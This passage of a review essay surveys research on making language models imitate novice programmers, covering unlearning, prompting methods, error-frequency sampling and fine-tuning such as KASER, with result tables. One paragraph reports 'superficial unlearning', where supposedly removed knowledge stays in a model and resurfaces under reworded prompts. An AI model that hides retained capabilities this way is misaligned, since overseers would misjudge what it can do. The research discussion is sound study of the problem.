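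The effect is small, and real names may simply sound more credible. Lee and colleagues had no human raters, so they can't say how people who truly didn't know the items would have answered. Still, the result is a reason not to check a simulated student by asking it what it knows.

### Removing the knowledge from the model

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove selected knowledge from a model's weights. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used it to make a Mistral model with seven billion weights simulate a Python novice. They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 programming concepts and chose 16 concepts for the model to forget. The training replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones, while a separate set of questions helped preserve the rest of the model's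 knowledge.

The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Training it to forget 10% of the questions on the chosen concepts lowered its accuracy to about 75%, and training it to forget 40% or more lowered its accuracy to below 50%. Adjusting how much the model is trained to forget therefore gives some control over its level of ability, which persona prompts for school grades often failed to provide.

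Unlearning also gives the simulated student room to improve. In one experiment, another language model coached the student by explaining its mistakes, and the researchers updated the student's weights after each exchange. On questions about exception handling, the model with the least unlearning began to recover within a few rounds, while models with more unlearning performed poorly for much longer. This is closer to gradual learning than anything a model with fixed weights can do. However, the pace depends on the training settings and the coach's explanations, and Song and colleagues did not compare it with that of real students.

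They also didn't compare the errors with real students' errors or ask the model to write programs. The paper's summary claims that the unlearned model responds more like a novice than prompted models do, but the paper lists that comparison as future work. It also gives no separate score for the concepts the model was supposed to retain. Such a score would help show whether the model lost one skill without losing the others, which *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) treats as the central question for prompted students too.

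A model trained on wrong answers could also learn to avoid the right one without losing the knowledge behind it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes such "superficial unlearning", in which the information remains in the model and can reappear. It found that some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, were still active in these cases. An unusual hint or a reworded question might therefore bring back the expert knowledge in a simulated student.

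### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering could help a model work out what a student believes, but it could also lead the model to solve the exercise, and the results are mixed.

Srivatsa and colleagues tried a prompt in which they told the model to first consider whether an average pupil would answer correctly and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. This prompt changed the model's scores more than their simpler prompts did, but it didn't always bring the scores closer to the average pupil's.

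In the feedback experiment, Do and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3 80B and concluded that reasoning makes a model more likely to solve the problem from scratch, but their figures only weakly support this. After a generic comment on an arithmetic problem, the reasoning version switched to the correct answer 95% of the time and the other version 93%, and both had an SFS of +0.01.

Zhang found much larger differences between models. Reasoning had almost no effect on average when a character couldn't understand the speech. But when the character couldn't hear the speech, reasoning reduced Qwen3.8 27B's leak from 73 to 18 percentage points. More reasoning effort also reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak of foreign speech from 26 to 3 points. In the tests of simulated schoolchildren, high effort made GPT-5.5 slightly worse within a conversation, and reasoning first didn't make GPT-5's student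 code more realistic.

The subject of the model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. Reasoning about the exercise leads the model towards the solution, while reasoning about the student can lead it to a mistake the student might make.

### Inability or a trained reluctance to be wrong?

A capable model might act too competently because it can't work out what someone without its knowledge would do. Or it might be able to work this out but rarely do so, because post-training has made correct answers so probable. "Reluctance" here means this learned tendency and doesn't imply a motive.

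*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for reluctance. It argues that role-play requires a model to suppress what it knows, whereas predicting a learner's answer lets it use that knowledge to find where the learner will go wrong. In one question, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, but the paper's system predicted that a particular third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The child did answer incorrectly.

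| Average share of correct answers | Real students | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade maths, China | 83% | about 50% | 83% |
| Secondary-school science exam, Brazil | 39% | about 82% | 38% |

Both methods used Qwen3.5 397B without further training, so the model was able to match the students' level. (On the third-grade questions, the role-played pupils were even too weak.) The system changed from the first person to the third, but it also predicted each learner's state in a separate step and used the prediction to limit the answer. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the predicted state.

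The predictions for individual answers were also less impressive than the averages. On the third-grade questions, the system correctly predicted whether an answer was right or wrong 75% of the time, but always predicting a right answer would have been accurate 83% of the time.

The feedback experiment also fits the idea of reluctance, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples was enough to make a model much more selective. However, the training could have created that ability rather than uncovered it.

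Other evidence suggests that models are unable to act as though they knew less. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no post-training, also struggle to "unknow" things that a persona shouldn't know. The same paper notes that base models can reproduce false beliefs and faulty methods typical of real people, so they may be able to make the necessary mistakes but not match them to a particular person.

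The studies of student code did not compare a base model with its post-trained version, a control that would help decide between the two explanations. Both models would need to be able to solve the exercises, and half of the prompts would state the misconception. If only the post-trained model kept returning to the correct answer, that would suggest reluctance. If both did so even when the prompt stated the misconception, inability would be more likely.

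## How far can better prompting go?

A prompt can openly ask for a wrong program, and can also describe the mistakes people make, without asking the model to forget what it knows. Such prompts largely solve the problem of code that is always correct. They do less to make the code's style look human, and researchers have hardly tested whether they can reproduce a beginner's slow progress.

### Asking for one logical error

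The strongest evidence for prompting comes from Keramati and colleagues. They took 37 Java exercises from an introductory course at Virginia Tech and 74,080 distinct faulty programs that students had submitted in 2019. They asked five models to write several student-like submissions for each exercise. Each submission had to compile and contain exactly one logical error.

The team tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest just asked for the programs. The second told the model to describe the intended slip in one to three sentences before writing the code. In the third, called Self-Refine, one copy of the model criticised the programs and another rewrote them, for up to four rounds.

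Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing who had written them. Students had written 205, and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the other 196 using Self-Refine. The judges thought a human had written 164 (83.7%) of Claude's programs. They also rated how plausible each error was as a beginner's mistake, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude's errors averaged 4.27 and the students' averaged 3.78.

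So a capable model can write a convincing wrong program when the prompt asks for one.

### Why the real errors seemed less plausible

It may seem odd that real mistakes looked less authentic than invented ones. The types of error explain much of it.

| Main fault | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task | 14.6% | 16.8% |
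| Misused method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable scope, data type or endless loop | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Other | 28.3% | 7.1% |

About a third of Claude's programs would have to move to a different category to match the students' mix. Claude wrote too many programs with faulty conditions and too few in the "other" category, which includes programs with several faults at once and programs whose whole approach is wrong. These are the two largest differences, at more than 21 percentage points each. In `mean_positive`, a textbook error would be writing `>=` instead of `>`. A messier attempt might look like this:

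```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    total=0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        count=0
        if nums[i]>0:
            total=nums[i]
            count=count+1
    return total/len(nums)
```

This program resets `count` on every pass through the loop, overwrites `total` instead of adding to it, and then ignores `count`. The plausibility scale measured whether an error reflected a genuine misconception. A judge can easily name the misunderstanding behind a single wrong comparison but not behind this program, even if a student really wrote it, so the scale favoured clear, isolated mistakes. Keramati and colleagues conclude that the model behaves like an "idealized novice", useful for illustrating one misconception at a time but less faithful to real student work.

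The prompt is partly responsible because it required exactly one error. Requiring several errors in some programs might have come closer to the students' mix, but the team didn't try that.

The 83.7% figure is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the judges recognised human code as human. If they also judged 84% of the students' programs to be human, they couldn't tell the two apart. If they judged 98% of them to be human, they could tell the two apart to some extent and would have classified about 58% of all the programs correctly. If they judged only 60% of them to be human, Claude's programs looked more human to them than the students' did.

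### How close the programs came to real submissions

Tree edit distance allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the judges. The table shows the averages, with ranges across the three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Between its own programs | To the nearest student program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47–63 | 16–25 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43–55 | 16–40 |
| GPT-4o | 25–40 | 20–50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59–73 | 57–87 |
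| GPT-5 | 53–60 | 81–101 |

On average, GPT-5's programs were closer to one another than to any student submission. Its errors were varied, but they appeared in programs unlike those students write. These distances are not adjusted for program length, so longer programs would account for some of the gap.

A short distance is weaker evidence of realism than it may appear, because each exercise had about 2,000 student programs to compare with, many of them presumably one mistake away from a correct solution. A correct solution with a random bug added might also have been close to one of them, but the study did not include this comparison.

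No kind of prompt was best for every model. Self-Refine produced the closest matches for Claude and Grok, but it raised GPT-4o's distance to 50, compared with 20 when that model described the slip first. For all the models, the match was generally worse on exercises with more student submissions, which are probably the ones where a teacher would most like to know what mistakes to expect.

### Adding figures about a whole class

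A prompt can also describe what students typically get wrong. MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues ran an early test in *Synthetic Students* (2024), asking GPT-4 to put bugs into correct programs. One prompt gave no guidance, another listed the types of error that students make, and a third added how often students make each one.

For Java, the list came from an analysis of 37 million attempts to compile student code. Without guidance, 68.8% of GPT-4's bugs were of types not on the list. That fell to 6.4% when the prompt included the list, and to 9.6% when it also gave the frequencies. The 68.8% figure exaggerates how unrealistic the unguided bugs were, because many were logical errors that students do make but the analysis didn't record, such as starting a loop at the wrong position.

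MacNeil and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' errors and those GPT-4 produced when given the frequencies. However, their percentages give that test result when the 18 types of error are merged into three groups: syntax, type and other. Individual types matched less well. Mismatched brackets made up 33.1% of the students' errors but 17.6% of GPT-4's, while a stray semicolon after an `if` or a loop made up 2.1% of the students' and 8.0% of GPT-4's.

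A second experiment, in the language C, covered only errors in which a loop goes one step too far or not far enough.

| Error in going through a list | Students | GPT-4, given the list | GPT-4, given the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.6% | 21% | 30% |
| Misses the first item | 20.9% | 21% | 21% |
| Misses the last item | 7.5% | 21% | 19% |
| Reads before the start | 6.9% | 20% | 21% |

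According to the prompt, 64.65% of students' errors were of the most common type, but GPT-4 produced that type less than half as often. GPT-4 wrote five examples per reply and, judging by the figures, seems to have usually included one of each type.

MacNeil and colleagues point out a simple solution to this problem. A computer can choose the type of error at random, using the known frequencies, and the model then only has to write a program with that error. The errors would occur at the right frequencies by design, but this method can't be used for a new exercise because its error frequencies aren't known yet.

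In *LLM-itation is the Sincerest Form of Data*, Leinonen, MacNeil and colleagues (2024) used information that is easier to collect: how often students' faulty programs fail each test. GPT-4o wrote 1,500 faulty programs for ten exercises in C and ten in Dart, a language used mostly for phone apps. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the average pass rates of GPT-4o's programs and the students'.

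| Information in the prompt | C | Dart |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise only | 19.3 | 12.2 |
| Exercise and tests | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| Exercise, tests and failure rates | 21.1 | 14.2 |

The extra information hardly helped. On a Dart exercise almost the same as `mean_positive`, the students' faulty programs passed 38% of the tests on average, and GPT-4o's passed 39% when the prompt contained only the exercise. GPT-4o's average fell to 21% when the prompt also included the students' failure rates.

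Even so, only the prompt with failure rates produced results for C that did not differ significantly from the students' in the paper's statistical test. The test pools the pass rates from all ten exercises, so a rate that is too high on one exercise can offset one that is too low on another. Leinonen and colleagues also compared only the code's test results, not its bugs or style.

Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may follow such figures more closely.

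### Adding one student's past work

A model can't predict from figures about a class which mistake a particular student will make. It needs something that student has written. In their maze study, Nguyen and colleagues prompted the model with one maze, its correct solution and a student's faulty attempt. The prompt also included a second maze with its solution, and the model had to write the same student's attempt at that maze.

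An expert scored each result on whether it captured the student's misconception and whether it suited the new maze. The overall score was the product of these two scores. The study used two sets of mazes.

| | Misconception | Fit to the new maze | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4, simpler mazes | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Human tutors, simpler mazes | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Prompted GPT-4, harder mazes | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
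| Human tutors, harder mazes | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

From a single example, GPT-4 captured the misconception nearly as well as the tutors did. Most of the points it lost were for handling the new maze badly. Newer models, which are much better at such puzzles, might well close that gap without fine-tuning. But the test covered only six misconceptions, all fairly clear, such as confusing left and right or ignoring conditions. Real submissions are seldom so easy to interpret. Duan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model worked better than prompting it with five in-context examples.

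Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, put far more information about the student into the prompts. They collected 50 Python exercises by each of 100 students, all completed within a week, and paid annotators to describe what the student had done in each one. The first 40 records served as the student's history, and the model had to simulate the other ten. It did so in three steps:

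1. The model lists the concepts in each past exercise, notes whether the student used them correctly, and combines these notes into a profile.
2. For a new exercise, it looks up the relevant concepts and the most similar past attempt. It then predicts whether the student will succeed and, if not, what will go wrong.
3. It writes a program to fit the prediction. For up to three rounds, it produces two revised versions, scores how well each fits, and keeps the better one.

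For `mean_positive`, the profile might record that the student often forgets empty lists. The model would then predict a division by zero and revise its program until it had that bug. Like the system by Jiang and colleagues, this method predicts the learner's behaviour before writing an answer.

The main experiments covered 15 of the students. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether the student would solve the exercise.

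| Model | Best simpler method | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's result is remarkable, but it's unclear why the same profile method helped Claude so little. The simpler methods are also a weak baseline, since several did worse than always predicting the more common outcome, which would be right at least half the time.

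The programs improved less than the predictions. On a scale from 1 to 5, OpenAI's o1-mini rated how closely GPT-4o's programs matched the students' real ones, and the average was 3.65 with the full method and at most 2.86 without the profile. Human raters compared the full method only with the next-best version, which for GPT-4o, Claude and Llama also used the profile. The full method scored 3.75 against 3.70 for GPT-4o and 3.27 against 3.24 for Claude, so people noticed almost no benefit from the repeated revisions. Llama gained somewhat more, scoring 3.08 against 2.88. For GPT-3.5, the next-best version used a randomly chosen past exercise instead of the profile, and people rated it 3.29, against 3.30 for the full method.

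Accuracy improved with more history and was still rising at 40 records. But weaker students remained harder to simulate than stronger ones. Wu and colleagues say this is because a correct program is easier to produce than a particular person's mistake.

### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt that produces one realistic mistake may produce the same mistake every time, so getting varied mistakes requires a different method. Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of this problem to human raters' preference for typical text, propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for, say, five answers and a probability for each. The user can also ask for only unusual answers, each with a probability below 10%.

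The idea is that the most typical response depends on the request. It is the most typical joke if the user asks for one joke about coffee, but a varied list if the user asks for five jokes with probabilities. When the team asked Claude 4 Sonnet for American states with probabilities, its average probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Ordinary prompts mostly returned California and Texas.

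In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more.

The probabilities may matter little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. A version of that prompt, apparently without the probabilities, covered 76.3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers together. Keramati and colleagues' prompts also asked for several answers together, which helps explain how their models could write varied programs at a temperature of zero.

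To simulate a class, one could ask the model for ten first attempts at `mean_positive`, each with a probability, and have a computer draw from them. But the probabilities would reflect the model's training text, which contains far more finished code than homework in progress. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments didn't include student code, so this use is untested.

More variety isn't always an improvement, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared four small instruction-tuned models with people who had solved the same programming problems. It divided the average similarity among a model's programs by the average similarity among the human ones, so a ratio above 1 means the model's programs are more alike than people's. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were above 1, but both Qwen models were below it, so a prompt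 that increased the Qwen models' variety would have moved them further from the human level.

### Taking a finished program apart

None of these prompts makes a model improve slowly. *Simulating Programming Traces and State Spaces for Hint Generation* (Dannath and Paaßen, 2026) avoids the problem by working backwards from a correct program, removing one line at a time until nothing is left, and then reversing the order. The trace grows line by line and always ends in a solution, whereas a model that works forwards might jump to the solution or never reach it.

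In the simplest version, a program picks a random block of code, such as the body of a loop, and deletes its last line without using a language model. Dannath and Paaßen compared the results with real traces from an introductory Python course whose software recorded every keystroke. Precision is the share of simulated unfinished programs that also occur in the real traces, and recall is the share of real ones that the simulation produces.

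| Starting point | Precision | Recall | Recall, allowing small differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' finished programs | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Finished programs by a language model | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The method works moderately well if the finished program comes from a student, and badly if it comes from a model. The researchers had asked for up to 61 solutions per exercise, based on 15 different approaches with simpler and more complex versions of each, but the results were still worse than with student programs. The finished program limits how human the steps leading to it can look. In the `mean_positive` example, if the trace is built from the polished solution, every step contains part of that solution, and the beginner's `for i in range(len(nums))` never appears.

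Prompted models were bad at removing lines. Qwen3-235B failed in 55.0% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B failed in 76.9%. Failures included returning the code unchanged or editing several lines. Fine-tuning on real traces reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 35.8%. Each failed case fell back to the simple deletion rule.

Prompting did better in the forward direction when it asked for only one line. Qwen3-8B exactly predicted a student's next step 20% of the time, twice as often as the best method based on simulated traces. Limiting the size of the edit is a simple way to stop a model from jumping to the full solution, but the main studies of student code did not try it.

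However, these traces show how a program grows as someone types it, not how it changes between submissions. Deleting lines makes a program incomplete but doesn't add mistakes, so the traces would never show a student dividing by `len(nums)`, seeing a test fail, and repairing only half of the problem. In the prompted version, 30% of the steps are meant to include an error or misconception, but the study has no separate test of whether those errors resemble real ones.

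### Which failures the prompts repair

| Method | Too correct | Too polished or uniform | No gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for one logical error | Repaired, but the errors are too tidy | Partly, depending on the model | Not tested |
| Error frequencies | Repaired, with roughly the right types | Not tested | Not tested |
| Test failure rates | Repaired, but pass rates are often far off | Not tested | Not tested |
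| One past attempt | Largely repaired for simple misconceptions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Profile and repeated revision | Largely repaired with GPT-4o, slightly with others | Partly | Not tested |
| Verbalized Sampling | Not tested on student code | More variety, though not necessarily a beginner's | Not tested |
| Removing lines | Gives unfinished programs, few real mistakes | Only if the finished program is a student's | Partly, for typing but not for resubmitting |

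Models therefore write overly correct code mostly when a prompt asks them to imitate a student but doesn't specify the mistakes. Getting the right mistakes in the right proportions is harder, and the methods that come closest rely on records of real students. This reduces one of prompting's main advantages, that it can work without such records. Wu and colleagues needed 40 annotated exercises per student. Fine-tuning needs many more records, but they can come from people other than the student being imitated, and they don't need annotations.

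The largest gap in the evidence is whether prompted models can imitate how students progress from one attempt to the next. None of these studies had a prompted model submit a program, read the autograder's reply and try again until it succeeded. A fair test would combine the best ideas: a profile of the student, a prediction of what the student will understand from the reply, and a limit on how much code may change. Until someone runs that test, we can learn little from the poor results of simple persona prompts about the best that prompting can do, even if it has formal limits.

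## What does fine-tuning learn from human code, and where does it fail?

Fine-tuning can teach a model roughly how often students write each kind of program, including programs that don't work. Fine-tuned models are much worse at predicting which mistake a particular student will make, and they still make fewer syntax errors than students do.

### Why the training objective favours a realistic mix

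Suppose that 10% of students' attempts at an exercise are correct, 50% contain a logical error and 40% a runtime error. The penalty that fine-tuning minimises, averaged over the attempts, is

expected loss = −Σ p log q

where p is the share of students' attempts of each kind and q is the model's probability for that kind. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| Model | Correct | Logical error | Runtime error | Expected loss |
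|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always correct | 98% | 1% | 1% | 4.15 nats |
| Nearly always the most common fault | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.31 nats |
| The students' own mix | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.94 nats |

The model that is nearly always correct gets a penalty of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, for each faulty attempt, and 90% of the attempts are faulty. The penalty grows without limit as the probability a model gives an attempt approaches zero, so a model does badly if it rules out anything that students regularly write. Expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the students' own mix.

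Real training penalizes a model for each token rather than for three kinds of program, but the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole program, so the same reasoning applies. By contrast, rewarding a model for passing tests gives it no reason to reproduce the students' faulty attempts.

Even the lowest loss in the table is little evidence that a model can predict an individual student's attempt. A model that matches the students' overall mix of attempts, but has no information about a particular student, produces the right kind of attempt only 42% of the time (0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4²), while always guessing a logical error would be right 50% of the time.

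To do better, the model needs information about the student. Suppose the students' earlier programs divide the class into two equal groups. In one, 20% of attempts are correct, 70% have logical errors and 10% have runtime errors. In the other, none are correct, 30% have logical errors and 70% have runtime errors. The overall mix is the same as before, but a model that recognises the group can lower the expected loss to 0.71 nats and produce the same kind of attempt as the student 56% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore favours individual prediction only as far as the available information allows.

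### What edit histories teach that finished programs do not

*Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns more from a student's successive versions of a program than from the last version alone. The data come from Pencil Code, a free website where learners write small programs, such as one that draws a snowman. The traces date from 2015 to 2024, and each contains the versions of a program that a student ran, in order and with times.

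The team trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on three forms of the data: the real traces, only the last program of each trace, and artificial traces that build up to the last program by adding lines. The model also learned a list of 768 numbers for each student, which could encode that student's habits.

The model trained on real traces wrote more varied programs than the model trained on last programs, and its final programs were about as close to the students'. Both results held when the team trained the two models on the same amount of text. With a larger model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training on traces also produced final programs slightly closer to the students'. For new students, the overlap in short sequences of tokens was 0.276 with traces and 0.246 with last programs, but each figure has an uncertainty of 0.013, so the gain may be partly chance.

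Training on real traces had a clearer benefit for imitating how students work. Ross and colleagues define backtracking as making an edit that takes the program further from its final version. The model trained on real traces reproduced some of the differences in how often students backtracked, especially for common assignments. Every step in the artificial traces moves towards the final program, so a model cannot learn backtracking from them.

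The team also gave the models broken programs by new students and let them continue. Between 60% and 64% of the continuations by the model trained on real traces ended in a program that ran without errors. For the artificial traces, the figure was 39% to 45%. That model could only add lines, so the team built another set of artificial traces with both additions and deletions, but it did no better, at 40% to 41%. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is because the artificial edits treat all lines alike, whereas students are more likely to get some parts of a program wrong than others. (A program that runs may still do the wrong thing, so this isn't a test of correctness.)

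Dannath and Paaßen's simulated traces, which also come from finished programs, probably have the same weakness.

Ross and colleagues then tested what the model had learned about individual students. They trained simple predictors on its internal representations to forecast behavior such as whether a student would backtrack and how many more attempts the student would make. Most forecasts were better with the right student's representation than with another student's. The exception was the forecast of whether the final program would run. The model apparently learned more about students' habits than about whether they would succeed.

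### Why ordinary fine-tuning can still collapse

KASER (Duan et al.) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on students' first submissions in two introductory courses. The Java course had 246 students and 50 exercises, and the Python course had 447 students and 84 exercises. The fine-tuned model still often wrote correct code, and it often repeated the same program.

In one Java exercise, a lottery ticket has three numbers. The program should return 20 if all three are the same, 10 if two are the same and 0 if all are different. A student checked for a matching pair first, so their program returned 10 even for three equal numbers. The fine-tuned model's two sample programs for this student were identical and correct.

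This need not contradict the argument about the objective, because real training stops well short of the lowest possible loss. The team started from an instruction-tuned model and had fewer than 9,000 training submissions per course, compared with 244,483 in the first ParaStudent study. So little student code may not be enough to undo the model's strong tendency to write correct programs.

The team sampled programs at a temperature of 0.7, which probably contributed too because it makes likely tokens even more likely. If the correct token has a probability of 95% and a beginner's mistake has 5%, this setting reduces the mistake's probability to about 1.5%.

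### KASER's three rewards

KASER adds reinforcement learning to correct these problems. It has three stages:

1. A separate model reads the student's earlier programs and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the student has mastered each concept, such as conditional logic.
2. The language model receives the exercise and these estimates, and the team fine-tunes it on the code the student really wrote.
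3. The language model writes five programs for the same student and exercise, and software scores each one. Training then makes the better-scoring programs more probable.

Each program's score is the sum of three rewards between 0 and 1:

- **Similarity** is the CodeBLEU score between the program and the student's real one.
- **Matching errors** is the number of errors that both programs contain, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If both programs are correct, the reward is 1.
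- **Diversity** is 1 minus the highest CodeBLEU score between the program and any of the other four. An exact copy therefore gets 0.

In the first attempt at `mean_positive`, the student divides by the wrong length and doesn't handle an empty list. The polished solution gets a reward of 0 for matching errors. A generated program whose only error is not handling the empty list has one of the student's two errors and gets 0.5. A program with both of the student's errors and two others also gets 0.5, so the model can't raise this reward just by writing badly broken code.

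Training compares the five totals with one another. Suppose four of the programs are copies of the polished solution, each scoring 0.5 for similarity and 0 for errors and diversity. The fifth resembles the student's program and scores 0.8 for similarity, 1 for errors and 0.5 for diversity. The totals are 0.5 for each copy and 2.3 for the fifth program, with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.72. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.5 for each copy and +2 for the fifth program. Training therefore makes the fifth program more probable and the copies less so.

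All three rewards seem necessary. When the team removed any one of them, the model matched the errors in individual students' Java programs only about as well as a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The rewards also target errors and variety more directly than the preference training by Koutcheme and colleagues, which mainly taught a model not to skip ahead.

### A class is easier to match than a student

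The team compared KASER with ordinary fine-tuning and with two kinds of prompt. One described the student based on earlier work, and the other contained the student's last five programs for other exercises. They also adapted ParaStudent by fine-tuning a model that received five earlier programs.

The table gives the overlap in errors for the Java course, calculated the same way as the reward for matching errors. "Best of five" means the model wrote five programs for each student and only the closest counted.

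| Method | One student's errors | One student's errors, best of five | All errors on an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a description of the student | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five earlier programs | 0.081 | 0.093 | 0.34 |
| Adapted ParaStudent | 0.100 | 0.198 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.70 |
| KASER | 0.157 | 0.276 | 0.75 |

KASER reproduced most of the kinds of error that the class made on an exercise, but its errors overlapped little with those of the student it was imitating (0.157). The Python results were similar, at 0.817 for the class and 0.178 for a student.

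The fine-tuned model also varied its output more than the prompted one. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the overlap for the better prompt only from 0.081 to 0.093, but more than doubled it for ordinary fine-tuning. The prompted model probably wrote much the same program each time.

However, the difference between 0.157 and 0.75 exaggerates how well KASER predicts a class's errors. The class score for an exercise ignores how often each error occurs, and the team's list has only about ten possible errors per exercise. If a class makes eight of the ten, a simulator that produces every error at least once scores 0.8 without predicting anything about the students. The two scores are also hard to compare because the individual scores come from tests on new students and the class scores from tests on new exercises.

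The improvements look smaller on a measure that accounts for how often each error occurs. On the Java data, the distance between the simulated and real error counts was 139.5 for the better prompt, 109.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and 105.0 for KASER. Fine-tuning clearly helps, but KASER's extra training brings the error frequencies only slightly closer to the real ones.

A much simpler tool can reproduce a class's mix of errors by drawing errors at their known frequencies, an approach similar to one MacNeil and colleagues proposed. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes such a tool for Prolog, a logic programming language. For most error categories, the simulated share was within 2 percentage points of the real share, although the tool uses no information about individual students.

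The scores for individuals also have problems. A language model, o4-mini, labelled the errors. On a sample, its agreement with human labellers was 0.75, compared with 0.81 between the humans, where 1 is perfect, so some mismatches are probably labelling mistakes. The labels can also be too broad. In the lottery exercise, one of KASER's programs correctly returned 20 for three equal numbers but did not detect when only the first and third were equal. The student's program had that fault and at least one other, but both programs received only the label "incorrect conditional logic".

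The comparison doesn't show the limit of prompting either. With five earlier programs in the prompt, the 32B prompted model in the table scored nearly four times as high as the 7B version, which reached 0.021, so a stronger model might score higher still.

### Why syntax errors remain rare

KASER reproduced 19.7% of the students' logical errors in the Java data, 13.0% of their runtime errors and 9.8% of their syntax errors. Ordinary fine-tuning reproduced 16.2%, 12.3% and 6.9%, respectively. The errors KASER most often missed included unbalanced braces, code that can never run and mismatched data types.

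Duan and colleagues attribute this to the enormous amount of syntactically valid code the model saw before it saw any student programs. A logical error can look like ordinary code, since `nums[i]>=0` is a normal expression in many programs. A missing brace is unusual almost everywhere, so fine-tuning has to overcome a much stronger tendency to avoid it.

Syntax errors may also be harder to predict. If a student misunderstands how to take an average, the same mistake may appear in several programs, but a typo such as a missing brace can happen on any line. The model would have to give each possible typo a small probability, and a low sampling temperature would make each one even less likely.

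Reinforcement learning can't easily fix this, because it can only reward errors that the model produces. If the model makes a particular syntax error in 0.4% of its programs, about 98% of groups of five programs will contain no such error to reward. Larger groups or deliberately inserted errors might help, but Duan and colleagues leave the problem to later work.

### What the training data cost

The amount of data a university needs depends on what the model should learn. KASER used about 11,000 submissions per course, and its reinforcement learning on the Java data took 27 hours on one graphics processor. Learning one misconception reliably can take far more examples than a class provides.

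In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with artificial algebra exercises. One of the misconceptions was expanding 3(x + 2) as 3x + 2. They trained three models with four to eight billion weights on ten misconceptions at once. The target was for each model to reproduce each misconception at least 90% of the time. With 80 examples of each, the models reached that target for only one of the ten. A class of 20 to 30 students wouldn't provide enough examples, especially of the rarer mistakes.

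The examples also had to include the steps of the calculation. When trained on only the final wrong answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even with 1,600 examples. This is encouraging for programming, because a program contains at least some of the student's steps and so gives a model much more information than an autograder score of 0.5 would.

When Liu and colleagues trained a model on a single misconception, it also became worse at problems where the misconception didn't apply. Adding correct examples largely fixed this, often with only one correct example for every four wrong ones. A simulator trained only on failed submissions might have a similar problem, so removing the successful ones may be a mistake.

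Privacy limits how much of this data researchers can collect and share. Pencil Code replaced students' names with codes, but comments in the programs can still reveal things about the people who wrote them. Ross and colleagues could tell from comments that some classes shared one account. They could also predict a student's average habits from the numbers the model learned for that student, so the trained model needs protection as well as the data.

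A new student has no such numbers yet. To learn them, Ross and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained only the new student's numbers. The generated programs became more similar to the student's after a single trace, and the benefit levelled off after about four. The amount of backtracking and the number of comments moved only slightly closer to the student's.

Fine-tuned models have more difficulty imitating students' code on new exercises. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the overlap with students' programs was 0.284 for familiar students and assignments but fell to 0.059 when the assignment was new. However, the model received only the assignment's title, which may contain little information about the program, and it did better when the title described the task. KASER, which received the full text of the exercise, covered most of the class's errors on new exercises, while Niousha and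 colleagues had mixed results on new problems.

When a model succeeds on new exercises, those exercises usually come from the same course as its training data. Duan and colleagues used two courses but trained and tested on each one separately. A model might learn what one teacher emphasises or which programs the course hands out in advance, and these patterns may be useless elsewhere. These experiments don't test how well a model trained on another university's students would work for a new course that has no records yet.

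### Does training on flawed code change unrelated behaviour?

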